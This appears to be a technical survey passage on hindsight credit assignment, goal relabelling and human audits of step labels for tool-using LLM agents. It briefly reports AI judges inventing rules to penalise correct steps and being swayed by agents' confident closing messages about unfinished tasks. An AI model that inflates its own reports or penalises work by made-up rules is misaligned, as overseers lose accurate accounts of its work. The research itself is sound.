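Labelling steps in hindsight can mean two procedures. *Hindsight credit* scores the steps of a finished run by their relation to its outcome on the original task. *Goal relabelling* changes the task but not the run, so that a failed run becomes a correct demonstration of something else. *AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) gives the example of an agent that searches seven suppliers and finds one just above the price cap. Hindsight credit would score each search for its part in the failure. Goal relabelling would change the request to something like a price comparison of the seven suppliers, which the agent did correctly.

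Both procedures are older than language-model agents. Hindsight experience replay (Andrychowicz et al., 2017) stores an attempt that missed its goal as a success at the goal it did reach. Hindsight credit assignment (Harutyunyan et al., 2019) trains a separate model to predict which action the agent took, given the state before the action and a later state. The action gets more credit for the later state if knowing that state makes the action look more likely.

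### The hindsight ratio

Suppose 100 runs of the bug-repair agent reach the point just after the search. In 50 of them the agent reads A next, and 20 of these succeed. In the other 50 it does something else, and 5 succeed. The probability of reading A is therefore 0.50 overall, but 0.80 given success, because the agent read A in 20 of the 25 successful runs. The *hindsight ratio* is the second probability divided by the first, which is 1.6.

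Bayes' rule leads to the same number by another route. Let $\pi(a \mid s)$ be the ordinary probability of action $a$ in state $s$, and $h(a \mid s, \text{success})$ its probability among runs that go on to succeed. Then

$$h(a \mid s, \text{success}) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)\,P(\text{success} \mid s, a)}{P(\text{success} \mid s)}$$

and dividing both sides by $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives

$$\frac{h(a \mid s, \text{success})}{\pi(a \mid s)} = \frac{P(\text{success} \mid s, a)}{P(\text{success} \mid s)}$$

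The right-hand side is the probability of success after the action divided by the probability before it. For reading A, that is 0.40/0.25, or 1.6 again.

Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GraphHCA*, turn this into a step reward. They assume that tools respond deterministically and that the chance of success depends only on the current state. The ratio for step $t$ is then $V(s_t)/V(s_{t-1})$, and its logarithm is

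$$\ell_t = \log V(s_t) - \log V(s_{t-1})$$

The table applies this to the success probabilities already assumed for the bug repair.

| Step | Action | Success probability before | After | Ratio | Logarithm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches the project | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| 2 | Reads A | 0.25 | 0.40 | 1.60 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| 3 | Edits A | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
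| 4 | Reads B | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 5 | Edits B | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.67 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| 6 | Submits | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

The logarithms add up to ln 5, or about 1.61, because the success probability rises fivefold over the attempt. The logarithm of the success probability is therefore another potential.

Logarithms and differences rank two actions from the same state in the same order, but they divide credit along a run differently. Editing B gets more than twice the credit of reading A with differences, but only slightly more with logarithms. Logarithms give more credit to early progress on hard tasks. A step that raises the success probability from 1% to 2% gets 0.69, more than any step in the table. Probabilities that small are hard to estimate, so a few lucky runs can produce a large reward.

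The ratio depends on the agent's habits as well as the task. No attempt can succeed without submitting the repair, but that step has a ratio of 1 because the agent always submits at that point. A high ratio means the agent could easily have done something worse.

### Putting the ending into the prompt

Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, get the hindsight probability from the policy itself. Their method, HCAPO, puts the successful ending into the prompt, alongside the situation the agent faced before a step. It then computes how likely the policy would be to write the action that the agent took. For an action with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the score is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, apart from a scaling constant:

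$$p^{H} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log \pi(y_j \mid y_{<j}, s, \text{ending})\right)$$

The model doesn't generate any new text, so the scoring takes only 8.3% of training time.

Computing the ratio requires dividing this score by the action's ordinary probability. HCAPO instead divides it by the average hindsight score of all steps in the same run. Tan and colleagues justify this by noting that an action's ordinary probability equals its hindsight probability averaged over the possible endings. But HCAPO averages over different actions in different states, all with the same ending.

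The substitution can reverse how two steps rank by credit. For example, suppose a run has two steps. Reading A has an ordinary probability of 0.50 and a hindsight probability of 0.80, and submitting has 0.98 for both. The true ratios of hindsight to ordinary probability are 1.6 for reading A and 1.0 for submitting. HCAPO instead divides both hindsight probabilities by their average, 0.89, which gives 0.90 for reading A and 1.10 for submitting, so the routine step gets more credit than the useful choice.

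HCAPO multiplies the result by the run's discounted outcome reward, standardises the product, and adds it to GRPO's advantage as a correction. In a successful run, it sets negative corrections to zero. In a failed run, the outcome reward is zero, so the product is zero for every step. The hindsight scores therefore can't separate the typo in B from the correct edit to A in the failed bug repair. Zhang lists HCAPO under "hindsight counterfactual analysis", but the method never compares an action with an alternative.

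*RELACE* (Chakrabarti and Indurthi, 2026) scores each action first in its original context and then with the run's final observation added. It divides the second score by the first, which is the missing denominator. It then divides this ratio by the run's average ratio, limits extreme values, and uses the result to weight the outcome reward. As in GiGPO, it compares the weighted rewards of actions taken from matching states.

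A test on WebShop with a 1.5-billion-parameter model supports the correction. GiGPO, which uses no hindsight, solved 73.8% of the tasks. Weighting by the hindsight score alone raised this to 75.8%. The full method reached 79.4%, though its results had a spread of 2.7 points. A version that weighted an action's own reward but compared it with unweighted rewards never got above 60.9%.

Both methods also depart from the original theory in how they use the ratio. Harutyunyan and colleagues' result for a task with a single final reward $R$ is

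$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{h(a \mid s, \text{outcome})}{\pi(a \mid s)}\,R\right]$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the success probability after action $a$, and the average covers all runs from state $s$, including those that took other actions. In the 100 runs above, 25 succeed, and weighting each by 1.6 gives 40/100, the correct 0.40 for reading A. HCAPO and RELACE instead apply the weight only to runs that contain the action. Of the 50 runs that read A, 20 succeed, and the weighted average is 0.64. For the other 50 runs, the ratio is 0.4 and the weighted average is 0.04, although the true success probability is 0.10. The order survives, but the gap is twice as large as it should be because the success of the action counts both in the weight and in the reward.

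A more serious doubt is whether a prompted model's answer is a conditional probability at all. If it is, learning how a run ended should, on average, make the actions in it look more likely. Of the 50 runs that read A, 20 succeeded, and the probability of reading A given success is 0.80. The other 30 were among 75 failed runs, so the probability given failure is 0.40. The average over the 50 runs is 0.56, which is higher than the 0.50 probability of reading A without knowing the outcome. The same inequality holds for any action if the probabilities are genuine.

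Chakrabarti and Indurthi measured the opposite. Over the first 50 updates on WebShop, the average score of the agent's actions was 0.92 in the original context and 0.28 with the ending added. These are per-token averages, so the inequality doesn't apply to them exactly, but a fall of more than two thirds suggests the extra text disrupts the model's predictions. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that hindsight information takes the model outside its usual data. Dividing by the run's average cancels a drop that affects all steps equally but leaves any drop that varies between steps. The problem shrinks as training continues, and the hindsight score averages 0.79 over the last ten of 200 updates.

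A detailed ending can also reveal the action. Suppose the agent adds a useless comment to file A. The comment remains in the final files, so a model given those files will assign the edit a high probability, although no test depended on it. Chakrabarti and Indurthi mention a 2023 method, COCOA, that addresses this by conditioning on the reward or on features relevant to it. They describe their own weights as measuring "retrospective relevance rather than causal contribution".

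### Estimating the ratio from shared states

Zhu and colleagues need no hindsight prompt because their formula requires only one success probability per state. They run eight attempts at a task and merge identical states into a graph. Let $\hat q(a \mid s)$ be the share of visits to state $s$ in which the agent took action $a$, and $s'_a$ the state that followed. The estimated success probability satisfies

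$$\hat V(s) = 0.95 \sum_a \hat q(a \mid s)\,\hat V(s'_a)$$

with a value of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for failing. The factor of 0.95 makes longer routes worth less, and it guarantees a single solution even if the agent went round in circles. Values below 0.01 count as 0.01, so that the logarithm stays finite.

An action's credit is the change in the logarithm of $\hat V$. The method standardises this credit among all actions taken from the same state and adds it to GRPO's advantage. A step in a failed run can receive positive credit if it led to a state from which other attempts succeeded.

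The closest competing method, GraphGPO, also builds a graph but scores each state by its shortest distance to success. Suppose two product pages are both two clicks from the right purchase, but 90% of attempts succeed from the first page and only 10% from the second, perhaps because the second has a misleading option. GraphGPO gives both pages the same score, while GraphHCA scores the first much higher. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the average in GraphHCA's formula with the best available action, success on ALFWorld fell from 95.7% to 90.1%, close to GraphGPO's 91.0%.

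The standardisation also removes most of what makes hindsight distinctive. All actions from one state share the same $\log \hat V(s)$, so subtracting their mean cancels it. Actions then rank by the success probability of the state they lead to, just as they would with labels from continued runs. GraphHCA adds a good way of estimating that probability from runs the developer already has. It saves little time over HCAPO. GraphHCA's calculations take 0.14 seconds in an iteration of about 220 seconds, and HCAPO's extra pass takes about 10 seconds.

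Like GiGPO, the method works less well when the agent's knowledge matters more than the state of its environment. If the graph for the bug repair used only the files, steps 1 and 2 would earn 0 instead of 0.22 and 0.47. A state that only one attempt visits gives no step credit. Zhu and colleagues tested the method on ALFWorld, WebShop and a version of Sokoban with images, where states recur often. On Sokoban, it won 84.0% of games, against 81.6% for GraphGPO and 71.1% for GRPO.

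### Removing a step and replaying the run

Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TrajEvolve*, determine whether a successful run needed each step, but not how much the step contributed. They remove one step from the run and replay the rest of the recorded actions in the environment. If a later action has become impossible, they remove that too. If the run still succeeds, they label all the removed steps "redundant" and leave them out of later replays. If it fails, they label the tested step "necessary".

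The steps have to go through this test in order. In one of the paper's examples, an agent goes to a cabinet, opens it, goes to the bathroom, returns to the cabinet and takes the clothes. Removing only the return trip makes the run fail, because the agent is still in the bathroom. If the trip to the bathroom is removed first, the return trip can be removed too, which shows that neither was needed.

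The order in which steps are removed also decides which one gets the credit when two steps do the same job. Suppose the agent makes two edits, either of which would fix the bug. The replay still succeeds without the first edit, so that edit is judged redundant and removed. The second edit is then necessary and gets all the credit.

Replay mislabels steps that gather information. If we remove the step that reads A from the bug repair, the recorded edit to A still goes through and all the tests still pass. Replay would therefore label that step redundant, although the agent could hardly have written the edit without it. To avoid this, Wen and colleagues label every information-gathering step necessary by default. This is reasonable for household tasks, where most steps change something. But in Cui and colleagues' software runs, only about one turn in twelve changed the repository, so nearly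 every step would be labelled necessary, including pointless searches.

During training, a successful run loses reward in proportion to its share of redundant steps, and each necessary step gets a bonus. Replay can't label steps in failed runs, so a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the labels from successful runs identifies the first redundant or invalid step. The steps before it get the bonus. In successful runs, the model's labels matched the replay labels on 95.1% of steps in ALFWorld and 87.6% in WebShop. In failed runs, its labels could be compared only with GPT-5.2's judgements, which they matched on 85.0% of steps in ALFWorld and 77.3% in WebShop.

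The labels also help to produce new training runs. Every five updates, TrajEvolve edits some earlier runs by removing redundant steps, correcting malformed actions, or having the agent continue from just before an error. It then trains on the edited runs that succeed. Removing this editing reduced performance more than removing the step bonus did, so better examples account for more of the gain than step credit. On ScienceWorld, a simulation of laboratory tasks with many information-gathering steps, TrajEvolve reached 95.3%, only slightly above GiGPO's 93.0%.

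### How much the methods gain

All four methods have results for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. The table shows their success rates in percent, along with the GRPO and GiGPO scores each paper reports for comparison.

| Work | Method | ALFWorld: GRPO | GiGPO | Method | WebShop: GRPO | GiGPO | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | HCAPO | 77.6 | 90.8 | 91.4 | 66.1 | 72.8 | 73.8 |
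| Chakrabarti and Indurthi | RELACE | 83.3 | 94.3 | 97.7 | 75.0 | 78.4 | 82.3 |
| Zhu and colleagues | GraphHCA | 73.4 | 93.8 | 96.9 | 75.4 | 82.0 | 82.4 |
| Wen and colleagues | TrajEvolve | 87.5 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 65.9 | 68.8 | 82.0 |

Every method clearly beats GRPO. But GRPO's score on ALFWorld varies by 14 points between papers, which is more than any method's lead over GiGPO on that benchmark. This is partly because the set-ups differ. An ALFWorld attempt can last up to 50 steps in the RELACE experiments and 30 in the TrajEvolve ones. We therefore can't tell from the table which hindsight method is best. RELACE and HCAPO also take their baseline scores from earlier publications, so even the comparisons within those two rows are not side-by-side tests.

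HCAPO's lead over GiGPO is the least convincing. It is 0.6 points on ALFWorld and 1.0 on WebShop, while scores vary by more than 2 points between training runs. An optional smoothing step, which shares credit between neighbouring steps, raised HCAPO's ALFWorld score from 91.4% to 96.9%, a far larger gain than its lead over GiGPO. On seven sets of search questions, Tan and colleagues report an average of 48.3% for HCAPO and 47.2% for GiGPO with the 7-billion-parameter model, but the seven HCAPO scores they list average 47.3%.

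These agents also specialise in the benchmark they train on. On WebShop, Chakrabarti and Indurthi measured 25.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol at its high setting, with no training on the task, and 79.4% for their own 1.5-billion-parameter model. The results show that hindsight credit helps a small model learn one environment quickly, but they give little evidence of how it would affect a stronger, more general agent.

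### Outcome bias and luck

A good decision can end badly, and a label based on the outcome will then tend to be too low. The earlier search of the most likely folder raises the success probability from 50% to 70% if it finds the file and lowers it to 35% if it doesn't. The logarithm of the ratio is therefore +0.34 or −0.36 for the same action. The correct ratio uses the average success probability of 56%, and its logarithm is +0.11. GraphHCA's formula assumes that an action's result doesn't depend on luck.

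Lucky successes cause the opposite error. Suppose the agent edits B without reading it, as in the earlier example of a lucky guess, and does so straight after the search, when its success probability is 0.25. One such edit in ten is right and raises the probability to 0.90, while the other nine lower it to 0.05. The right edit has a ratio of 3.6, higher than any step in the table. Yet the average success probability after a blind edit is only 0.135, so the decision to edit blindly has a ratio of 0.54. The ratio of 3.6 is correct for the exact text the agent wrote, but training is likely to spread the habit of editing blindly to other tasks, and 0.54 is the correct ratio for that habit.

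Over many attempts, training will still discourage blind edits if it penalizes the failed ones as precisely as it rewards the lucky ones. HCAPO makes this less likely because it adds a specific bonus to actions in successful runs but can't single out the bad actions in failed runs.

An AI judge can also work in hindsight if its prompt includes the rest of the attempt or the correct answer. This would improve some labels. When labelling the edit to A, for example, the judge could read B and would no longer need to answer "cannot tell". But the extra information can also hide a mistake. In Xu and colleagues' example, the agent claimed from memory that King Diamond was born in Germany. He is Danish, so he is still the right answer to a question about which of two musicians comes from Europe. A judge given the right answer could easily overlook that the claim was false and that the agent had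 found no evidence for it, because the claim led to that answer.

Showing the judge the later observations but hiding the final result would reduce this bias, though the observations will often reveal how the attempt ended. A developer could also collect two labels for each step. A judge that sees only what the agent had seen by then would label whether the decision was sensible, and a judge that sees everything would label whether it worked.

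Another option is to have a model predict what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. For step 3, it might predict that if the agent had checked which files call the function before editing A, the agent would have read B first and avoided breaking anything. If a developer can't restore the earlier state and try the alternative, the prediction may be the only evidence available, and the log may not show whether it is right. Zhang classes judges, probability ratios and simulated continuations as proxies until someone checks them against real continuations or interventions.

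### Learning from runs that fail

Hindsight credit depends on successful runs, which are rare early in training. If every attempt at a task fails, the estimated success probability is zero in every state, so the estimates can't distinguish useful steps from the rest. Most groups of attempts in the TRCA researchers' sample had no successes. To avoid this problem, Wen and colleagues use a larger model, with 14 billion parameters, to produce about 2,000 successful runs, and train their step classifier on them before the policy starts learning.

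Concise successes are even rarer on long tasks. Suppose, in Wen and colleagues' simplified model, that half the steps offer a tempting but useless action and the agent takes it 20% of the time. About 11% of 20-step runs then contain no wasted step, compared with 0.4% of 50-step runs. The model treats mistakes as independent, so the exact figures don't carry over to real agents.

Goal relabelling gets positive examples from the failures themselves. Ding's pipeline, AgentHER, has four stages:

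1. A classifier assigns each failed run to one of six types, such as an incomplete attempt, a broken constraint or a tool error. It discards runs with serious reasoning errors or no useful results.
2. A model or a set of rules lists what the agent achieved and the facts in the tool outputs that support it.
3. GPT-4o-mini writes a new task that the run fulfils. The task has to read like a natural request, be about as complex as the original, and claim nothing that the observations don't support. A second model, Qwen2.5-72B, then checks whether the run really completes it.
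4. A program converts the accepted pairs of task and run into training data. Some of these data present the run as a demonstration to imitate. Others teach the model to prefer the run paired with the new task over the same run paired with the original task.

The third stage allows up to three tries, and normally both models' confidence must be at least 0.5, the threshold that worked best. If no try meets this requirement, the pipeline can keep a new task based on GPT-4o-mini's confidence alone, if it is at least 0.4. This fallback weakens the second model's check.

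Ding tested the method on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on realistic websites, using 612 tasks to collect runs and 200 others for evaluation. GPT-3.5-turbo produced 3,000 failed and 500 successful runs, and the pipeline relabelled 2,144 of the failures at a total cost of $2.98. The table shows results for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. The last column gives the share of accepted relabels that human reviewers considered invalid.

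| Training data | Tasks completed (%) | Bad relabels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs with their original tasks | 13.9 | |
| Successful runs only | 17.8 | |
| AgentHER with random new tasks | 20.4 | |
| AgentHER without a confidence threshold | 22.3 | 15.0 |
| AgentHER without the second model | 25.7 | 5.9 |
| AgentHER in full | 26.5 | 2.9 |

The full method gained 8.7 points over training on successes alone. Across four models, the gain was 7.6 to 8.7 points on WebArena and 7.6 to 11.4 points on ToolBench, a collection of tasks that require web services. The strongest competing method, which extracts reusable workflows from successful runs, completed 22.4% of the WebArena tasks with the same Qwen model.

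Random task descriptions give 2.6 of the 8.7 points, so part of the benefit seems to come from other features of the training, such as more practice with the format of web actions. The remaining 6.1 points depend on the new task matching what the agent did, which is good evidence that relabelling works.

The low rate of bad relabels is less certain. Three reviewers judged a sample of 200 relabels. The full method accepted 137 of these, and the reviewers found four of them invalid, a rate of 2.9%. Without the second model, they found ten invalid among 169, so the apparent halving of the error rate could be chance. On ToolBench, the rate was 4.0% with the second model and 7.7% without it. The confidence threshold has a clearer effect, but it also discards valid data, since the reviewers considered 38.7% of the rejected WebArena relabels valid.

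Even a correct relabel doesn't separate useful steps from wasted ones. It treats the whole run as a good demonstration, so an agent trained on it also learns to imitate the detours and repeated searches. If an agent happens to find a page by clicking links at random, the relabelled run presents random clicking as the way to find it. A developer could combine the two hindsight procedures by changing the task and then removing redundant steps, but Ding leaves the runs unchanged.

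The agent also produces fewer failures that can be relabelled as it improves. Ding repeated the process twice with new failures from the trained Qwen model. The success rate rose from 26.5% to 27.9% and then 28.2%, while the share of failures the pipeline could relabel fell from 71.5% to 66.0%.

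## Checking step labels against human judgement

Ding's reviewers only had to decide whether each relabelled run completed the new task. Auditing step labels means judging every step, and people often disagree about steps. A developer therefore has to measure how closely people agree with each other before measuring how closely the automatic labels agree with them.

### Carrying out an audit

1. Sample runs that resemble the ones the labels will train on. Include successes and failures, and long runs as well as short ones.
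2. Write the label rules before anyone starts, with examples of difficult steps.
3. Have two people label every step independently, without seeing the automatic labels.
4. Measure how often they agree, then have them settle their differences by discussion. If they agree poorly, revise the rules and try again on new runs.
5. Compare the automatic labels with the settled ones.

The number of runs matters more than the number of steps, because labels in the same run tend to be right or wrong together. If a judge is right 80% of the time, 400 unrelated steps give a standard error of 2 percentage points. If the 400 steps come from 40 runs, the standard error could be as high as 6 points.

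*Step accuracy* is the share of steps, pooled over all runs, on which the automatic label equals the human one. *First-error accuracy* is the share of runs in which both sets of labels have their first −1 on the same step, or in which neither has a −1. *Cohen's kappa* corrects agreement for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance if each labeller used each label as often as before but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement.

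In the failed bug repair, the agent makes a typo in B at step 5 and then submits. Suppose people label the first four steps +1 and the last two −1, and two AI judges each mislabel one step.

| Labeller | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Step accuracy | First error found | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | | | |
| Judge X | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 83% | No | 0.67 |
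| Judge Y | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | 83% | Yes | 0.57 |

Judge X marks the correct edit to A as an error, and only first-error accuracy reveals this. Judge Y has a lower kappa because it gives +1 more often, which raises the agreement expected by chance. A judge that gave +1 to every step would have a step accuracy of 67% and a kappa of 0.

### How far people agree

*AgentProcessBench* is the largest audit of this kind for tool-using agents, with human labels for 8,509 steps from 1,000 runs. Fan and colleagues had five models each attempt 200 tasks, 50 from each of four benchmarks: HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several Wikipedia articles; GAIA, which has harder research questions that need web tools; BFCL, which tests sequences of function calls; and τ²-bench.

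The labellers gave each step one of three labels:

- **+1** if it was correct and clearly advanced the task, for example by using a tool properly, narrowing down the possibilities or fixing an earlier mistake.
- **0** if it was reasonable but had little effect, such as repeating a plan.
- **−1** if it was wrong or harmful, for example because the agent misread a result, invented evidence, broke a policy or repeated a failed action unchanged.

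Steps that depend on an uncorrected mistake also get −1, which Fan and colleagues call the *error-propagation rule*. In the failed bug repair, the submission gets −1 because the agent submits without fixing the typo.

A step gets +1 only if it is sound and makes progress, so a labeller could defend either +1 or 0 when the agent searches the most likely folder and finds nothing.

Two people labelled each run and agreed on 89.1% of steps, with a kappa of 0.767. These figures imply that they would have agreed on about 53% of steps by chance, so their agreement was roughly three quarters of the way from chance to perfect.

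Each labeller could, however, see the official solution and the labels suggested by three AI models. The final labels matched each model's on only 66.9% to 72.1% of steps, so the labellers didn't simply copy them. But seeing the same suggestions may make two people's labels more alike, even if both judge the suggestions critically.

To check this, Fan and colleagues had a new group relabel 100 of the runs without the models' suggestions. The new labels matched the original ones on 84.06% of steps. The researchers conclude that the suggestions mainly made the work easier. That is possible, but the suggestions may also have influenced the first group, which would explain the five-point drop. Either way, 84% is the better estimate of how often a new annotator following the rules would reproduce the labels.

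Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of AI suggestions on annotators in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*. Annotators judged the outcome and process of 106 runs by a web-browsing agent, first on their own and then after seeing the verdict and reasoning of an AI judge called the Universal Verifier. The process judgement was a single verdict on how well the agent worked throughout the run, not a label for each step. An agent that finds the right product but then meets a login wall can pass on process and fail on outcome.

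The table shows how often two annotators agreed about the same run.

| Judgement | Agreement before | Kappa before | Agreement after | Kappa after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 79.6% | 0.57 | 82.5% | 0.53 |
| Process | 72.8% | 0.45 | 72.8% | 0.40 |

Annotators agreed less about process than about outcome, both before and after they saw the AI verdict. After they saw it, their agreement on outcomes rose, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, fell. Nearly all the changed verdicts went from success to failure, which left fewer successes and made chance agreement more likely.

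The annotators changed 16.6% of their outcome verdicts. Some changes corrected real mistakes. One annotator had accepted the agent's choice of cleaning service because the agent had filtered for weekly visits, then realised that the recommended provider came from a different source, which never confirmed weekly visits. But the changes also made the AI judge look more accurate, raising its kappa with the annotators on outcomes from 0.39 to 0.63.

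Rosset and colleagues report that the judge agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. For outcomes, this holds only if we count the verdicts people gave after seeing the judge's. For process, it also holds for people's first verdicts, where the judge's kappa was 0.43, but people agreed less with each other on process than on outcomes. A developer can measure agreement independently and still catch human mistakes by hiding the automatic labels until people have finished, recording the agreement figures, and then reviewing the disagreements without changing those figures.

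### How closely models match people

Fan and colleagues tested 20 models as judges. Each model received a complete run in one prompt and labelled every step, with instructions to consider only what the agent knew at that step. The table shows percentage results for eight of the models. "Thinking" means the model reasons at length before answering.

| Judge | Step accuracy | First-error accuracy |
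|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, thinking | 81.6 | 65.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 78.3 | 55.0 |
| Kimi-K2.5, thinking | 75.9 | 62.4 |
| GPT-5.2, thinking | 71.0 | 57.5 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 68.5 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 63.2 | 46.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.1 | 40.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 54.4 | 42.1 |

The best judge scores within three points of the 84% that the new group of people reached, although that figure comes from only 100 runs. The judge is a Gemini model, and none of the suggestions shown to the labellers came from a Gemini model, so they can't have favoured it directly. Stronger models have appeared since this test, so the best judge today may well do better.

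About 63% of all steps are labelled +1, 32% are −1 and 5% are 0, as estimated from the published label shares and average run lengths. A program that labelled every step +1 would therefore score about 63%, which is higher than eight of the 20 models and makes a score of 60% less impressive than it sounds.

Labelling every step with the run's outcome is a more informative comparison, because outcome-only training does the same. In the table below, the columns for the two simple rules are estimates from the same published figures.

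| Tasks | Correct steps in failed runs | Correct steps in successful runs | Accuracy of always +1 | Accuracy of copying the outcome | Accuracy of the best judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 25.5% | 82.3% | 53% | 73% | 75.8% |
| GAIA | 27.1% | 80.9% | 38% | 66% | 79.7% |
| BFCL | 64.3% | 91.8% | 77% | 59% | 81.8% |
| τ²-bench | 47.3% | 89.3% | 66% | 66% | 83.4% |
| All | | | 63% | 65% | 81.6% |

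Giving every step its run's outcome as a label gets about a third of the labels wrong. The best judge halves that error rate overall, but on HotpotQA, where runs are short and most steps in failed runs are wrong, it is hardly more accurate than copying the outcome. The comparison slightly favours copying, because it uses the outcome, which the judge doesn't need. The best open model, Qwen3-30B, beats copying by only three or four points overall.

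The share of correct steps is also a poor way to compare agents. The smallest of the five agents, Qwen3-4B, completed the fewest tasks but had a fairly high share of correct steps, because it tended to give up early on hard tasks and so had less time to make mistakes.

Fan and colleagues examined Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-30B in detail and found that both gave +1 too often, including to steps that people had labelled 0 or −1. The bias was stronger in Qwen3-30B. The judges missed small factual errors in long texts, subtle misuse of tools and repeats of failed actions. They also sometimes invented a rule and penalised a correct step for breaking it.

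The judges had the most trouble with neutral steps, which they often labelled +1. The value of a search can depend on whether the agent later uses the results, which the step alone doesn't show. Only about 5% of steps are neutral, so a judge that never used the label would lose at most five points of step accuracy, and the overall score barely reflects this weakness. It could still matter in training, because a judge that gives +1 to pointless searches rewards the agent for making more of them.

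Finding the first error is harder than labelling steps, especially in long runs. On the longest quarter of runs in each dataset, the models' step accuracy fell by 3.8 to 13.5 points and their first-error accuracy fell by 10.8 to 21.7 points. In HotpotQA and GAIA, many first errors occur at the first step, often because of a malformed tool call. In customer service tasks, they tend to come later, when the agent breaks a policy or misreads a new request from the user.

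Fan and colleagues trained a judge on the human labels from 800 of the runs, using reinforcement learning with step accuracy as the reward. Its accuracy on the other 200 runs rose from 55.3% to 74.6%. They don't say whether they kept all five runs of each task on the same side of the split, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with the tasks.

Judges have similar problems with agents that operate a computer through its screen. *CUARewardBench*, by the Youtu-Agent Team (2025), has human labels for 272 runs and 346 steps. It defines a good step as one that raises the probability of success, but the annotators estimated this by eye, without continuing the runs. They also labelled only decisive steps. The 182 good ones advance the task in a way that isn't obvious, and the 164 bad ones look reasonable but damage it. These steps are harder to judge than average, but the selection leaves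 out most of the redundant steps that cause problems in *AgentProcessBench*.

GLM-4.5V, the best of the seven open models tested, reached 82.0% accuracy on outcomes and 67.9% on steps. Always answering "good" would give 52.6% on steps. Changing the prompt barely affected the model's step accuracy, but it did change the kind of errors the model made.

| Prompt for GLM-4.5V | Good steps accepted | Bad steps caught | Accuracy |
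|---|---|---|---|
| Run up to the step | 89.0% | 44.5% | 67.9% |
| Complete run | 66.1% | 67.7% | 66.9% |

The judge missed more than half of the bad steps when it saw only the run up to the step, which is unsurprising because the steps were chosen to look reasonable. It caught more of them when it saw the complete run, but it also rejected a third of the good steps. The two prompts also differ in their instructions, so hindsight may not explain the whole change. Their accuracy is similar, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would miss that the first prompt produces far more undeserved rewards and the second far more undeserved penalties.

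*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found the same leniency in judgements of whole computer-use runs. It tested 27 models as judges on 1,019 runs with human verdicts. The judges accepted failed runs about three times as often as they rejected successful ones. Claude Opus 4.8, the most accurate, matched the human verdict on 89.7% of runs.

The judges seem to rely heavily on what the agent writes about its own work. Removing the agent's thoughts and actions from the prompt changed 22.7% of the verdicts, while altering the screenshots changed only 5% to 7%. A confident closing message can therefore mislead a judge even when the screenshots show an unfinished task.

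People also graded successful runs on how efficiently the agent worked and how well its actions fitted the request. GPT-5.5 matched these grades best, with an average accuracy of 63.5% when each grade is weighted equally, compared with 89.5% accuracy on outcomes. The two scores have different chance levels, but Rosset and colleagues also found lower agreement on process than on outcomes.

### Choosing the better of two actions

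An auditor can also show the judge a right action and a wrong one from the same point in a run and ask which is right. This avoids neutral labels, and random guessing scores 50% on average. *ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) contains 984 such pairs, drawn from four tool-use benchmarks.

The wrong actions came from two methods. For some tasks, a model followed the known solution up to a given step and then proposed its own next action, which counted as wrong if it used a different tool or different main arguments from the solution. For the rest, a model attempted the whole task and failed. Another model then compared the run with a reference, picked out the first error and wrote a corrected action.

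Both procedures make mistakes, because a different action may be just as good and the annotating model may blame the wrong step. Li and colleagues therefore asked GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 whether the action labelled correct was strictly better than the other. They kept a pair if all three models agreed that it was and dropped it if none did. People checked some of the pairs on which the models split. In a random sample of 100 pairs that passed the models' filter, human reviewers agreed with the labels on 96.

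The results below are percentages of pairs on which a model chose the right action. The average gives each benchmark equal weight.

| Judge | GTA | ToolTalk | BFCL | ToolSandbox | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.5 | 93.0 | 45.9 | 70.0 | 75.1 |
| GPT-5 | 87.3 | 82.5 | 44.1 | 83.7 | 74.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.6 | 80.1 | 35.2 | 62.1 | 63.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 63.5 | 66.2 | 30.1 | 37.8 | 49.4 |
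| ToolPRM-Base | 38.1 | 65.1 | 47.7 | 77.7 | 57.1 |
| ToolPRM-CoT | 55.1 | 56.9 | 57.7 | 83.0 | 63.2 |
| ToolPRM-GRPO | 84.7 | 73.3 | 86.4 | 70.0 | 78.6 |

Of the seven open language models tested, only Qwen3-14B averaged above 55%. Four PRMs built for mathematics or web browsing, including Math-Shepherd (50.9%), averaged between 49.2% and 52.8%, so their training barely transferred to tool calls.

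The three ToolPRM models start from Qwen3-4B and train on pairs from BFCL and ToolSandbox. Each uses one of the three ways of training a judge described earlier. The base version learns only the right choice, the CoT (chain of thought) version also learns to imitate explanations written by GPT-5-mini, and the GRPO version adds reinforcement learning after supervised training.

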